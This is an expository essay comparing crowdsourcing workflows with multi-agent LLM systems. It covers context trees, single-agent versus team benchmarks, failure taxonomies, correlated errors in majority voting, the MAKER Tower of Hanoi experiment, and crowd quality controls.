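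One study used the 8-puzzle, a small board of numbered tiles that the player slides into order, and let each worker make only one move. The researchers warned that workers with so little context could get stuck on difficult positions and return the board to positions that earlier workers had already left, a problem they called thrashing. Solving the puzzle often means moving a tile away from its correct place for a while, and a newcomer who sees only the board may move it straight back.

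In another version, each worker also saw the previous worker's move and a short explanation of it. One worker noticed a sequence of moves that would help and described it to the next. The researchers thought the puzzle would otherwise have taken many more steps. They were reporting work in progress and gave no success rates, so the example doesn't show how often such notes help.

Extra context can also do harm. The CrowdForge team worried that workers who saw each other's answers would think alike, and gpt-3.5-turbo seemed to repeat story ideas more when it had a list of ideas to avoid. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents answered questions over several rounds. Many of the failures emerged after the agents first saw each other's answers. Agents agreed too early, dropped a correct minority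 answer or kept a wrong interpretation from one round to the next. The study classified only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often seeing other answers helped.

### Context Trees

Some judgments depend on the whole of a long text. A gunshot could be the turning point of a political film or one of dozens in a war movie, and a worker who sees only that scene can't tell which. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) designed a crowd workflow for such cases. They pointed out that CrowdForge and Turkomatic relied on a single worker to combine results when software couldn't, so neither system could handle more material than one person could take in.

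One of their tests used *Hard Feelings*, a short story by Barbara D'Amato about two police officers accused of leaving a man to die in a burning apartment. One officer says the man's forehead was cold, and the other says it was still warm. The man was already dead, but his body felt warm to the officer who had just been handling snow and cold to the one who had been touching a hot wall. A worker who reads only the scene with the snow cannot know that it explains the ending.

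The workflow goes up a tree of summaries and then back down. Verroios and Bernstein divided the story into 29 passages of about 145 words each. On the way up, each worker read and summarized a group of four neighboring passages, with four workers assigned to each group. Workers at the next level read the summaries of three groups, voted for the best summary of each, and wrote one summary covering all three groups. This continued until one summary covered the whole story.

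Workers also chose the most representative passage at each step, so people near the top could still read some of the original. The requester supplied a standard name for each character, because summaries were harder to combine when one worker used a first name and another a surname.

Other workers then rated the importance of each part, working down from the summary of the whole story. They saw that summary and any summaries between it and the part they were judging. For each part, they described the most important event, which made them read the summary, and rated the event from 1 to 7.

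The program then scaled the ratings so that no part could score higher than the section it belonged to. If a section's score was 0.5 and a worker rated its three parts 3, 3 and 6, the parts got 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. People tend to overrate whatever they have just spent time on, and the scaling stopped the best scene in a trivial subplot from outranking the climax.

To check the results, Verroios and Bernstein hired four experienced freelancers to read the story and watch a 104-minute film, then rank the 15 most important scenes in each. They compared the tree's results with those of Mechanical Turk workers who saw only four consecutive scenes and others who saw everything.

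For the film, the tree's top choices matched the experts' three to four times as often as those of workers with a partial view, for lists of up to eight scenes. For the story, they matched about one and a half times as often. Workers who had seen the whole film did not do significantly better than the tree, but workers who had read the whole story did.

The researchers also tried giving workers the top summary without the steps in between. For the story, this worked about as well as the full tree, because one summary could cover nearly all the important events. For the film, it was better than a partial view but clearly worse than the tree. How much context workers needed therefore depended on how much of the plot would fit in a summary.

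Rating the film with the tree cost $210, more than the $160 for four expert freelancers. Workers with a partial view cost $60, and workers who watched the whole film cost $80.

The method makes more sense for material that no worker would read in full. Verroios and Bernstein calculated that with about four items in each group, a tree costs roughly three times as much as partial views, however long the material is. Each worker still reads only a few passages or summaries. They also tested the method on a word puzzle with 462,400 pieces, in which sequences of words formed letters and numbers, and sequences of those formed a picture of a tennis player. The first pass produced a rough picture, which workers then used to correct mistakes further down the tree.

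The main test covered only one story and one film. The statistical comparison varied which workers' ratings counted but kept the same summaries, so it can't show how often a poor summary near the bottom spoils the result. If the workers who summarized the fire had left out the snow, people higher up might never have learned about it. In this case, the scenes with the snow and the hot wall were both in the tree's top five and the experts' top five.

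### The argument for a single agent

An agent that keeps the full record doesn't have to decide in advance which details will matter. Yan also argues for a single agent because agents make small choices without reporting them. A better summary would not fully solve this, because the agent writing it may not know which choices will matter to someone else.

Besides his Flappy Bird example, Yan gave a real one. In 2024, many models were bad at editing code, so developers had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often misread slight ambiguities in the description and made the wrong edit. By 2025, developers more often had one model both decide on the change and make it. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone,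 where information gets lost as people pass it on.

For projects too long for one context, Yan suggested having another model compress the history into its key details, events and decisions. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, replied that the compressing model is already a second agent. The objection is partly about what counts as an agent, but the compressing model faces the same problem as the workers who wrote summaries for a context tree. Yan acknowledged that compression is hard to get right and said that Cognition had trained a smaller model for it.

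Others replied that the argument applies more to some kinds of work than others. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, argued that reading is easier to split than writing, according to Plushcap. Two agents can search different files without interfering with each other, but if they both change a program, their changes may conflict. Yan had described a similar arrangement in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which as of June 2025 used helper agents mostly to answer questions and never worked in parallel with them. The main agent got the answer without keeping the whole search in its context.

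By 2026, Yan was describing a practical design he called "map-reduce-and-manage", in which a manager splits the work, other agents do it, and the manager combines the results. This is close to CrowdForge's partition, map and reduce, except that the manager stays for the whole job. He also reported that an agent reviewing code found more problems when it had not seen the writing agent's context, although the writing agent then needed its own fuller context to decide which complaints mattered.

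Some of the remaining problems would be familiar to a crowdsourcing requester. Yan found that managers gave overly detailed instructions even when they did not know the code well. Agents did not pass on discoveries relevant to the others' work unless Cognition had designed the system to make them do so. Unlike CrowdForge's workers, Yan's agents could send such messages, but they had not learned when to.

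### One agent against several on the same budget

Yan was describing one company's experience with code. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a controlled comparison of a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their results without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent handed out subtasks and checked the results.
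- In a decentralized team, the agents debated in rounds until they reached a consensus.
- In a hybrid team, there was a lead agent, but the others could also talk to each other.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same instructions and tools for every design. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations of model, design and task set. Each design had the same total budget, an average of 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per attempt, so a single agent could reason for longer than any one member of a team.

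The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, averaged over the models, and how much that rate changed with two of the team designs. The changes are relative, so +80.8 percent for financial analysis means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
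| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing bugs in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Decentralized teams did best at web research (+9.2 percent) and office tasks (+5.6 percent). Averaged over all tasks and team designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than a single agent, but this average combines large gains on one set of tasks with large losses on another.

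The run records help explain the difference. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work.

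In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effects on operations, before the lead agent combined their findings. The researchers' complexity scores for financial analysis (0.407) and Minecraft (0.419) were almost the same. The difference was whether agents could work on the parts without waiting for each other.

The token limit probably made the losses larger. It was 4,800 tokens, or about 3,600 words, so three agents sharing it would have about 1,200 words each, including messages to one another. The test is fair for a developer with a fixed budget, but less informative for one who would pay more for a better result, since a team with a larger budget might lose less.

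Kim and colleagues concluded that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. If that is right, teams should become less useful as models improve. The evidence for a precise threshold is weak, though. Decentralized teams did better than a single agent at office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9 percent of the time.

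The statistical support also weakened when the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks. A single agent's success rate remained a clearly significant predictor of success in general, which mostly means that tasks that are easy for one agent are easy for teams too. The link between a high single-agent success rate and losses from adding agents became only suggestive.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the increase in wrong answers. The teams' failure rate was about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

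Kim and colleagues found that agents did not always use earlier information in their context. They recorded "context omission", in which an agent fails to refer to something already established that it needs for the current step. The rate was 15.8 to 25.2 percent for the baseline and 8.3 percent for centralized teams, where a lead agent combined the findings.

The study has other limits. Two of the task sets used only 20 tasks per combination, so a single success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers did not adapt the instructions to each model.

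They also varied team size with two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the decentralized team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for building applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, although total tokens kept rising as the team grew.

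### Turkomatic's failures and the agents'

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 types of failure from 150 records of agent teams at work, then applied this list to 1,642 records from seven systems. The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking.

The table compares the failures in this list, and one from Kim and colleagues, with those of the crowd workflows. The percentages are shares of all failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. Most of the models were older, so the shares may differ for current systems.

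| Failure | Crowd workflows | Agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the goal | A worker misreads a subtask, and later work follows the mistake | An agent drifts away from the task (7.4%) |
| Repeating steps | A worker writes a subtask that restates the task | An agent redoes finished work (15.7%) |
| Not stopping | Workers keep finding tasks too big, so the plan keeps growing | An agent doesn't recognize that it has met the conditions for finishing (12.4%) |
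| Splitting badly | One poor outline spoils a whole article | Three agents share a crafting job that needs one |
| Leaving work unclaimed | Nobody accepts a vague or badly paid task | Does not arise, since a program can start another instance |
| Losing the conversation | Does not arise, since workers have no conversation to lose | An agent restarts the discussion or returns to an earlier state |

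Crowd work and agent work are most alike in the problems caused by bad splits. In both settings, whoever divides the work may not know enough about the job or about how others will read the instructions, and later workers tend to build on the resulting mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a line of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents settled on a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. CrowdForge's writers similarly had to accept the outline they were given.

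Crowd workers and AI agents can both lose track of the goal, but the cause can differ. A Turkomatic worker who thought "chairs" meant furniture had never seen the whole request, and showing it to them would have solved the problem. An agent can lose track of the goal even with the whole request in its context. Adding more text would not help in that case, and could make things worse if the context is already long.

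Turkomatic's workers repeated themselves while planning, before anyone had finished the work, whereas agents often redo steps they have already completed. The 8-puzzle is the closer precedent because its workers could undo each other's progress. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) claims that step repetition requires a shared process and does not arise when each agent has its own context. The puzzle workers shared a board but no conversation, and Zhang and colleagues thought positions could still repeat. Agents with separate contexts may therefore still repeat steps if they work on the same files.

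*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* also lists failures that come from keeping agents apart, such as when one agent has a capability that the others never discover. Soylent had a similar problem because its small tasks gave skilled editors no way to suggest larger changes.

Turkomatic's loop continued because each worker judged a new task too big, while an agent may keep running because it doesn't recognize that it has finished. A program can stop either one by limiting how many times workers may split a task or how many turns an agent may take. The limit prevents runaway costs but can also end a job before it is complete.

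Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues separated problems caused by the workers from those caused by the workflow. Crowd workers get tired, while models invent facts and get stuck repeating text. But papers in both fields reported errors that spread from one step to the next and incoherent finished work, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attributed to the workflow. Crowdsourcing is therefore a better guide to the failures caused by dividing a job than to those of an agent that loses track of its own long record.

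## Whether votes by copies of one model correct errors as crowd votes do

Soylent's designers paid five people to rewrite a passage and five others to vote on the results, because they expected some of the work to be wrong. A developer can give the same tasks to copies of a model, but the extra answers help only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes.

### Why five voters can beat one

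Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one worker's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. The chance that exactly three are right is 30.9 percent, exactly four 36.0 percent, and all five 16.8 percent, so a majority is right 83.7 percent of the time. With 15 such workers, a majority is right 95 percent of the time, and this approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

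Now suppose that in half of all cases the five workers give the same answer, perhaps because they all misread the same ambiguous phrase or all know the same fact. The shared answer is still right 70 percent of the time, so voting doesn't improve accuracy in these cases. In the other half, the majority is right 83.7 percent of the time, which makes overall accuracy 76.8 percent. Voting therefore gains only half as much as it would if the workers always answered independently. Adding more voters helps only in the cases where they answer independently, so accuracy can't rise above 85 percent however many vote.

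*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that when a question has many possible answers, voting can work even if each voter is right only 30 percent of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. If the other 70 percent is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 7 percent, and a large enough vote will find the right one. But if one wrong answer gets 40 percent, it will usually win, and adding voters makes that more likely.

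When the votes come from one model, developers call this method self-consistency. The program asks the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. The guide reports that 40 answers per question raised the score of PaLM, an older Google model, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on a set of school math problems. The method suits math because a problem has many possible wrong answers, so errors tend to split the vote.

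### Weighting voters by their reliability

Crowd workers differ in how careful they are, and a requester who knew which workers were reliable could give their votes more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' reliability without knowing any of the right answers. Their example was patient records, where observations can be wrong and the true answer may be unknown.

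In *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, a software documentation page from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, the method starts with estimates of the probable right answer to each question, which can come from a plain majority vote. The program compares each worker's answers with these estimates to work out how often the worker makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those error rates and all the workers' answers to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

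The program keeps a separate rate for each kind of mistake. If a worker often labels wolves as dogs but never labels dogs as wolves, that worker's "wolf" is much stronger evidence than their "dog". The weights can also overturn a majority. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, one worker who is right 90 percent of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for their answer. Five workers who are each right 60 percent of the time and all choose the other answer give it combined odds of only 7.6 to 1.

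The calculation depends on independent errors, because the program treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Suppose three copies of a model always give the same answer and are right 70 percent of the time, while two people answer independently and are each right 90 percent of the time. The copies win every majority vote, so the program first treats their answers as correct. It then estimates that the copies are always right and that each person is right only 66 percent of the time, because that is how often each person agrees with the copies. In the next round it gives the copies even more weight. The final answers are right 70 percent of the time, although either person alone would have done better.

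If all the voters are copies of one model with the same instructions, they have the same long-run accuracy, so weighting their votes by accuracy gives the same result as a plain majority vote.

### How often one model repeats its mistakes

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers from the same model match. Each model answered each of 1,171 math, science and general knowledge questions eight times. Two of the models, from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, so Althoubi could test the effect of reasoning while keeping the model's weights the same.

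Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons (two models on five sets of questions). On 500 math problems, the smaller model gave 522 different answers without reasoning and 339 with it. When Althoubi looked only at questions that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning, the result held in all nine comparisons with enough data.

The reasoning mode also made fewer mistakes, so the vote mattered on fewer questions. The share of questions where fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average. Across all the models, voting with eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors on the math problems, with or without reasoning. On the other four sets, it removed about 16 percent of the errors with reasoning and 9 percent without. Voting among copies therefore helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent.

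A developer could try to improve the vote by giving more weight to answers the model seems confident about. Althoubi tested seven ways of doing this across 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. In one model, a high probability for the chosen answer was a sign that the answer was right when reasoning was off but wrong when reasoning was on.

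In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models, each with seven or eight billion weights, answer 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and had four answer options. Voting with all 64 answers raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for one model and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for the other. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for the first model and 65.7 percent for the second.

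These results are compatible because voting makes a model's most common answer win more often, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one wrong answer 50 percent of the time, a vote among 64 of its answers is right only a few percent of the time. On questions where the right answer is the most common, voting raises accuracy. Some questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points, which outweighed many smaller losses. Both models were weak at these questions, so their most common answer was wrong more often than a stronger model's would be.

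Strong agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to which questions to put to a vote. Even on the questions where its answers agreed most, the better model's most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found something similar in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose answers agreed with each other more than the smaller version's did but were no more accurate. According to Althoubi, the paper also found the larger model wrong on 48 percent of the GPQA questions where more than 80 percent of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because the answers came from students who had run the models separately for a course.

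Copies can agree on a mistake without seeing each other's work. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some of a model's runs to estimate how strongly it favored each wrong answer to a question. They then simulated voters who had these preferences but answered independently, and compared the results with the model's other runs. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers.

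For the GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA but only 59 to 78 percent on competition math. Those data came from a different source with unrecorded settings, so the difference may have nothing to do with the models. Yan's point that separate instances are not biased toward each other's work is correct but covers only part of the problem, because instances with the same weights favor the same answers to a question from the start.

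Larger commercial models can have this problem too. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested three runs of Google's Gemini on questions about things that a video implies but doesn't show. A majority vote of the three runs scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for one ordinary request and 80.2 for the best of the three. At least two of the runs often made the same mistake, such as counting a person twice because they appeared in two shots.

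### Do different models make different mistakes?

The obvious remedy is to mix models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other, HELM, with 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

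The table compares their results with Althoubi's for one model answering repeatedly. The last column gives the rate for voters who pick at random among the wrong options.

| Who answered | Questions | Wrong answers that matched | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, no reasoning (Althoubi) | GPQA Diamond, 3 wrong options | 61–65% | 33% |
| One Qwen3 model, with reasoning (Althoubi) | GPQA Diamond, 3 wrong options | 74–77% | 33% |
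| Pairs of different models (Kim, Garg and colleagues) | HELM, 3 wrong options | 60% | 33% |
| One Qwen3 model, no reasoning (Althoubi) | MMLU-Pro, 9 wrong options | 59–60% | 11% |
| One Qwen3 model, with reasoning (Althoubi) | MMLU-Pro, 9 wrong options | 75–77% | 11% |
| Pairs of different models (Kim, Garg and colleagues) | Larger leaderboard, mostly 9 wrong options | 42% | 13% |

Mixing models seems to reduce the overlap, but different models still share far more mistakes than independent voters would. The rows are only roughly comparable because Althoubi counted only questions that a model got wrong at least twice, and the leaderboards included many weak models.

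The strength of the models matters because Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors. So did models from the same company, or of similar size or design, but the link with accuracy remained after the researchers controlled for these factors. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

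Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement to expect from two independent models with the same accuracy:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
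```

On questions with four options, two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate would agree about 81.3 percent of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 90 percent of the time, their similarity is about 0.46, where 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would and 1 means they always agree. The full version of this measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, so it also reflects how close two models are when their top answers differ.

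Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike. They warned that this could weaken panels of models, because shared mistakes would look like independent confirmation. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, and multiple-choice questions, which give models few wrong answers to choose from.

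A panel can also do worse than its best member when the other members are much less accurate. If one model is right 90 percent of the time and two others 70 percent, a majority vote of the three is right 86.8 percent of the time, even if their errors are independent. If the two weaker models were right 80 percent of the time, the vote would be right 92.8 percent of the time. For an equal vote to beat its best member, the voters therefore need similar accuracy as well as different mistakes.

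*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which the paper presents as a sign of knowledge that voting fails to recover. But if the questions had four options, 15 voters guessing at random would include at least one right answer about 98.7 percent of the time.

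In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. No weighting of the votes could have produced the right answer to any of the 160 questions, because no model had voted for it.

### Ways to make copies differ

Developers can raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. The answers then vary more, but the model still favors the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite evidence that changing the temperature or the prompt did little to vary one model's output, such as the code it wrote.

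Rewording the question can help when the mistake comes from the wording. Althoubi reports that shuffling the answer options in the audit of GPT-4.1's agreement lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50 to 29 percent. Some of the earlier agreement had therefore come from the order of the options. A developer can keep this effect from looking like agreement about the answer by giving each copy the options in a different order.

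Rewording a question will not correct a model's false belief. If the model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it will probably give that date each time. One copy with the text of the treaty would be more useful than ten without it. For legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends using a better model or providing reliable source material.

Disagreement among copies can still show which questions need checking. The Gemini video system used its three runs mainly to detect uncertainty and tested the majority vote only for comparison. If three copies give three different answers, at least two are wrong, and the program can send the question to another model or a person. This check can't detect a mistake that all three copies share.

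### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, presented MAKER, the crowd-style design with the strongest result so far. Its task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually failed beyond five or six disks.

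In MAKER, each instance made a single move. It received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. A program passed the new position to the next instance. The researchers argued against giving agents human job titles and defined each agent only by its tiny task.

For each move, the program collected answers until one had *k* more votes than any other. With *k* = 3, an answer could win by 3 votes to 0, 4 to 1 or 5 to 2. The program therefore collected few votes on easy moves and more on those that caused disagreement.

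If each answer is right with probability *p* and every wrong vote goes to the same alternative, the chance that the right answer wins is:

```
p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)
```

An instance that is right 99 percent of the time has odds of 99 to 1 of being right. Requiring a lead of *k* votes raises these odds to the power of *k*, so a lead of three gives 970,299 to 1. The table shows this calculation for the full puzzle.

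| Lead required | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Wrong moves expected in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, because the first four answers usually agree. Voting therefore turns certain failure into near-certain success with roughly four times as many answers as a single attempt. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need just a few more votes per move.

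The calculation works only if the steps are small. If each instance made 1,000 moves before the vote, only about 1 in 23,000 attempts would contain no mistake, and the program would have to run a very large number of attempts to find several that matched.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Its error rate on these moves was around 1 in 1,000, lower than the 1 percent in the table. At that rate, a lead of three gives a 99.9 percent chance of a perfect run. They used that lead, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

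#### What a shared error would do

The formula assumes that more votes always favor the right answer. If all copies made the same mistake on one move in 100,000, no voting lead would be large enough to correct it, and about ten moves in the full puzzle would go wrong. The chance of a perfect run would then be about 1 in 36,000. For a 95 percent chance, these shared mistakes would have to occur on fewer than about 1 in 20 million moves.

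Errors shared by all copies are difficult to test for in advance. The researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. But finding no shared errors in a test of that size rules out only rates above about 1 in 3,300, and a rate just below that could still cause about 300 failures in the full puzzle. The perfect run is better evidence that such errors were very rare on this task.

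Copies did share some errors. The researchers found more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong than independent mistakes would produce. They reduced these shared errors by discarding any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format. Once the model became confused, it tended to go in circles, and the error rate rose from about 1 in 1,000 to around 1 in 10 for very long answers. A crowdsourcing requester might similarly reject an incorrectly completed form without checking its answers.

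Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and several instances misread the bottom disk of one peg as the top one. They gave disk 13 as the one to move, when the right answer was disk 2. The researchers printed two of these wrong answers, which make the same move but place the disk at opposite ends of the list. Because votes had to match in both the move and the new position, the program counted these as different answers. Splitting the wrong votes probably helped the right answer win.

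#### What the puzzle supplied

The puzzle was already divided into steps, and the prompt included a strategy that gives the one correct next move in any position. Everything the next instance needed fit in a list of 20 numbers. The crowd workers on the 8-puzzle also saw the whole board, but they had no shared strategy.

The puzzle also made voting easy. Every move had one right answer, so a program could count identical answers without judging their meaning. This would not work for rewriting a paragraph, because two good rewrites would almost never match word for word. The researchers knew the correct move for any position, so they could measure the model's error rate before paying for the full run. They acknowledged that a short program can also solve the Tower of Hanoi. They used the puzzle to test whether a long chain of model calls could follow a known procedure, and left the harder job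 of finding the procedure for later work.

In a preliminary experiment, the model had a larger role in dividing up the task. Some instances split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposed splits, and others solved the smallest parts. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. This resembles Turkomatic's loop, where redundancy had not fixed bad plans. Unlike a road trip or a software project, though, multiplication has a known way of splitting the work, and the split can't change what the requester wants.

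*LEAD* (2026), which used the one-step method as a baseline on the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, explains that an instance seeing only the current position cannot be misled by mistakes in a long history. But it also cannot notice an earlier instance's wrong move, so the vote has to catch every error when it happens.

### Crowd votes have become less independent

Crowd workers' votes were never fully independent. None of Soylent's proofreaders knew the abbreviation "GUI", and five more workers from the same pool might not have known it either.

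Language models have made the votes even less independent. If 46 percent of workers used AI models, the upper figure from the 2023 Swiss research, about 43 percent of randomly chosen groups of five would include at least three who did. If those workers all pasted the question into the same model and copied its answer, that answer would often win the majority vote regardless of what the others thought.

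This is close to a worst case, because workers use different models and some correct the model's answers. But requesters can no longer assume that five accounts will give them varied human answers, and Dawid and Skene's method could make the problem worse by rating the workers who copied the same model as the most reliable.

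## Checking work, low effort and gaming the checks

A vote does little to correct a mistake that most voters share, and it can't stop a worker from pasting in someone else's text or clicking through without reading. Requesters on Mechanical Turk therefore also used other controls. The table lists the main ones and what each requires of the worker.

| Control | How it works | What it relies on | Does a model instance have it? |
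|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewers | People who did not produce an answer judge it | Reviewers with no stake in the answer and different blind spots | A fresh copy has no stake, but it has the same blind spots |
| Questions with known answers | The requester mixes in questions whose answers they know and drops workers who miss them | Workers who can't spot the test questions and want to be paid | It has no pay to lose, though its mistakes still show how reliable the model is |
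| Qualification tests | Workers must pass a test before they can take a task | A lasting person whose skill stays much the same | Yes, since every copy has the same skill |
| Worker ratings | The site shows how many of a worker's past answers requesters approved | A lasting identity and a wish for future work | Only the model has a record, and the instance has no future work to lose |
| Feedback during the task | Someone assesses one piece of work before the worker starts the next | Learning, and a willingness to revise | Within one context; it is lost afterwards unless a program passes it on |

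### Controls that depend on pay and reputation

Questions with known answers can discourage low effort as well as detect it. Bernstein and colleagues describe how Kittur discouraged Lazy Turkers on Mechanical Turk by asking questions such as how many sections an article had. A worker has to open the article to count its sections, and then has less to gain from skipping the reading.

Asking for a count would not work as a check on a model instance, because the instance has the whole article in its context from the start and could count correctly without weighing the article's merits. Tasks with known answers are still useful for measuring how often a model goes wrong, and MAKER's designers used them this way before they paid to run the full puzzle.

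Qualification tests suit models better than people in one respect, because one test covers every copy of a model. On Mechanical Turk, a test qualified an account, which more than one person could use. For *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Ali and colleagues interviewed 118 crowd workers in India. One, a student whose application for an account had failed because of an old address, worked through another man's account and gave him 20 percent of his earnings.

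Worker ratings were also a weak check on quality. Gray and colleagues report that even an approval rate in the low 90s shut workers out of most tasks. When 92 percent is a bad score, ratings can identify the worst workers but do little to distinguish among the rest. In *Crowd Guilds*, the Stanford Crowd Research Collective called such scores "notoriously inflated and uninformative" and proposed that workers certify one another through double-blind review, in which neither side knows the other's identity.

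Ratings worked better as a threat than as information about workers. One worker in Gray's study, who lived mainly on his Mechanical Turk income, asked friends which requesters could be trusted before he took their tasks, because a few rejections could end that income. A developer can measure a model's record over thousands of runs, which gives far better information than an approval rate, but the threat of a bad record can't make an instance take more care.

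### Feedback while the work is going on

Most crowd workers heard nothing about their work except whether the requester had accepted it, often days later. Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012), in *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, tested whether quicker, more detailed feedback would help. They asked 207 workers to review six products they owned and paid $1.50 to those who completed all six. One group got no feedback. Another group checked each of their own reviews against a list of ten features of a good review, such as comparing the product with others. For the third group, a member of the research team assessed each review against the same list and added comments while the worker wrote the next one.

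The researcher rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from. Reviews averaged 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with the researcher's feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. The last two did not differ significantly. Over the series, ratings of the self-assessors' work rose by about a quarter of a point per review, while ratings for workers without feedback stayed flat.

All the workers had read the main points in their instructions, so the checklist gave the self-assessors no new information. They seem to have benefited from applying it to their own work.

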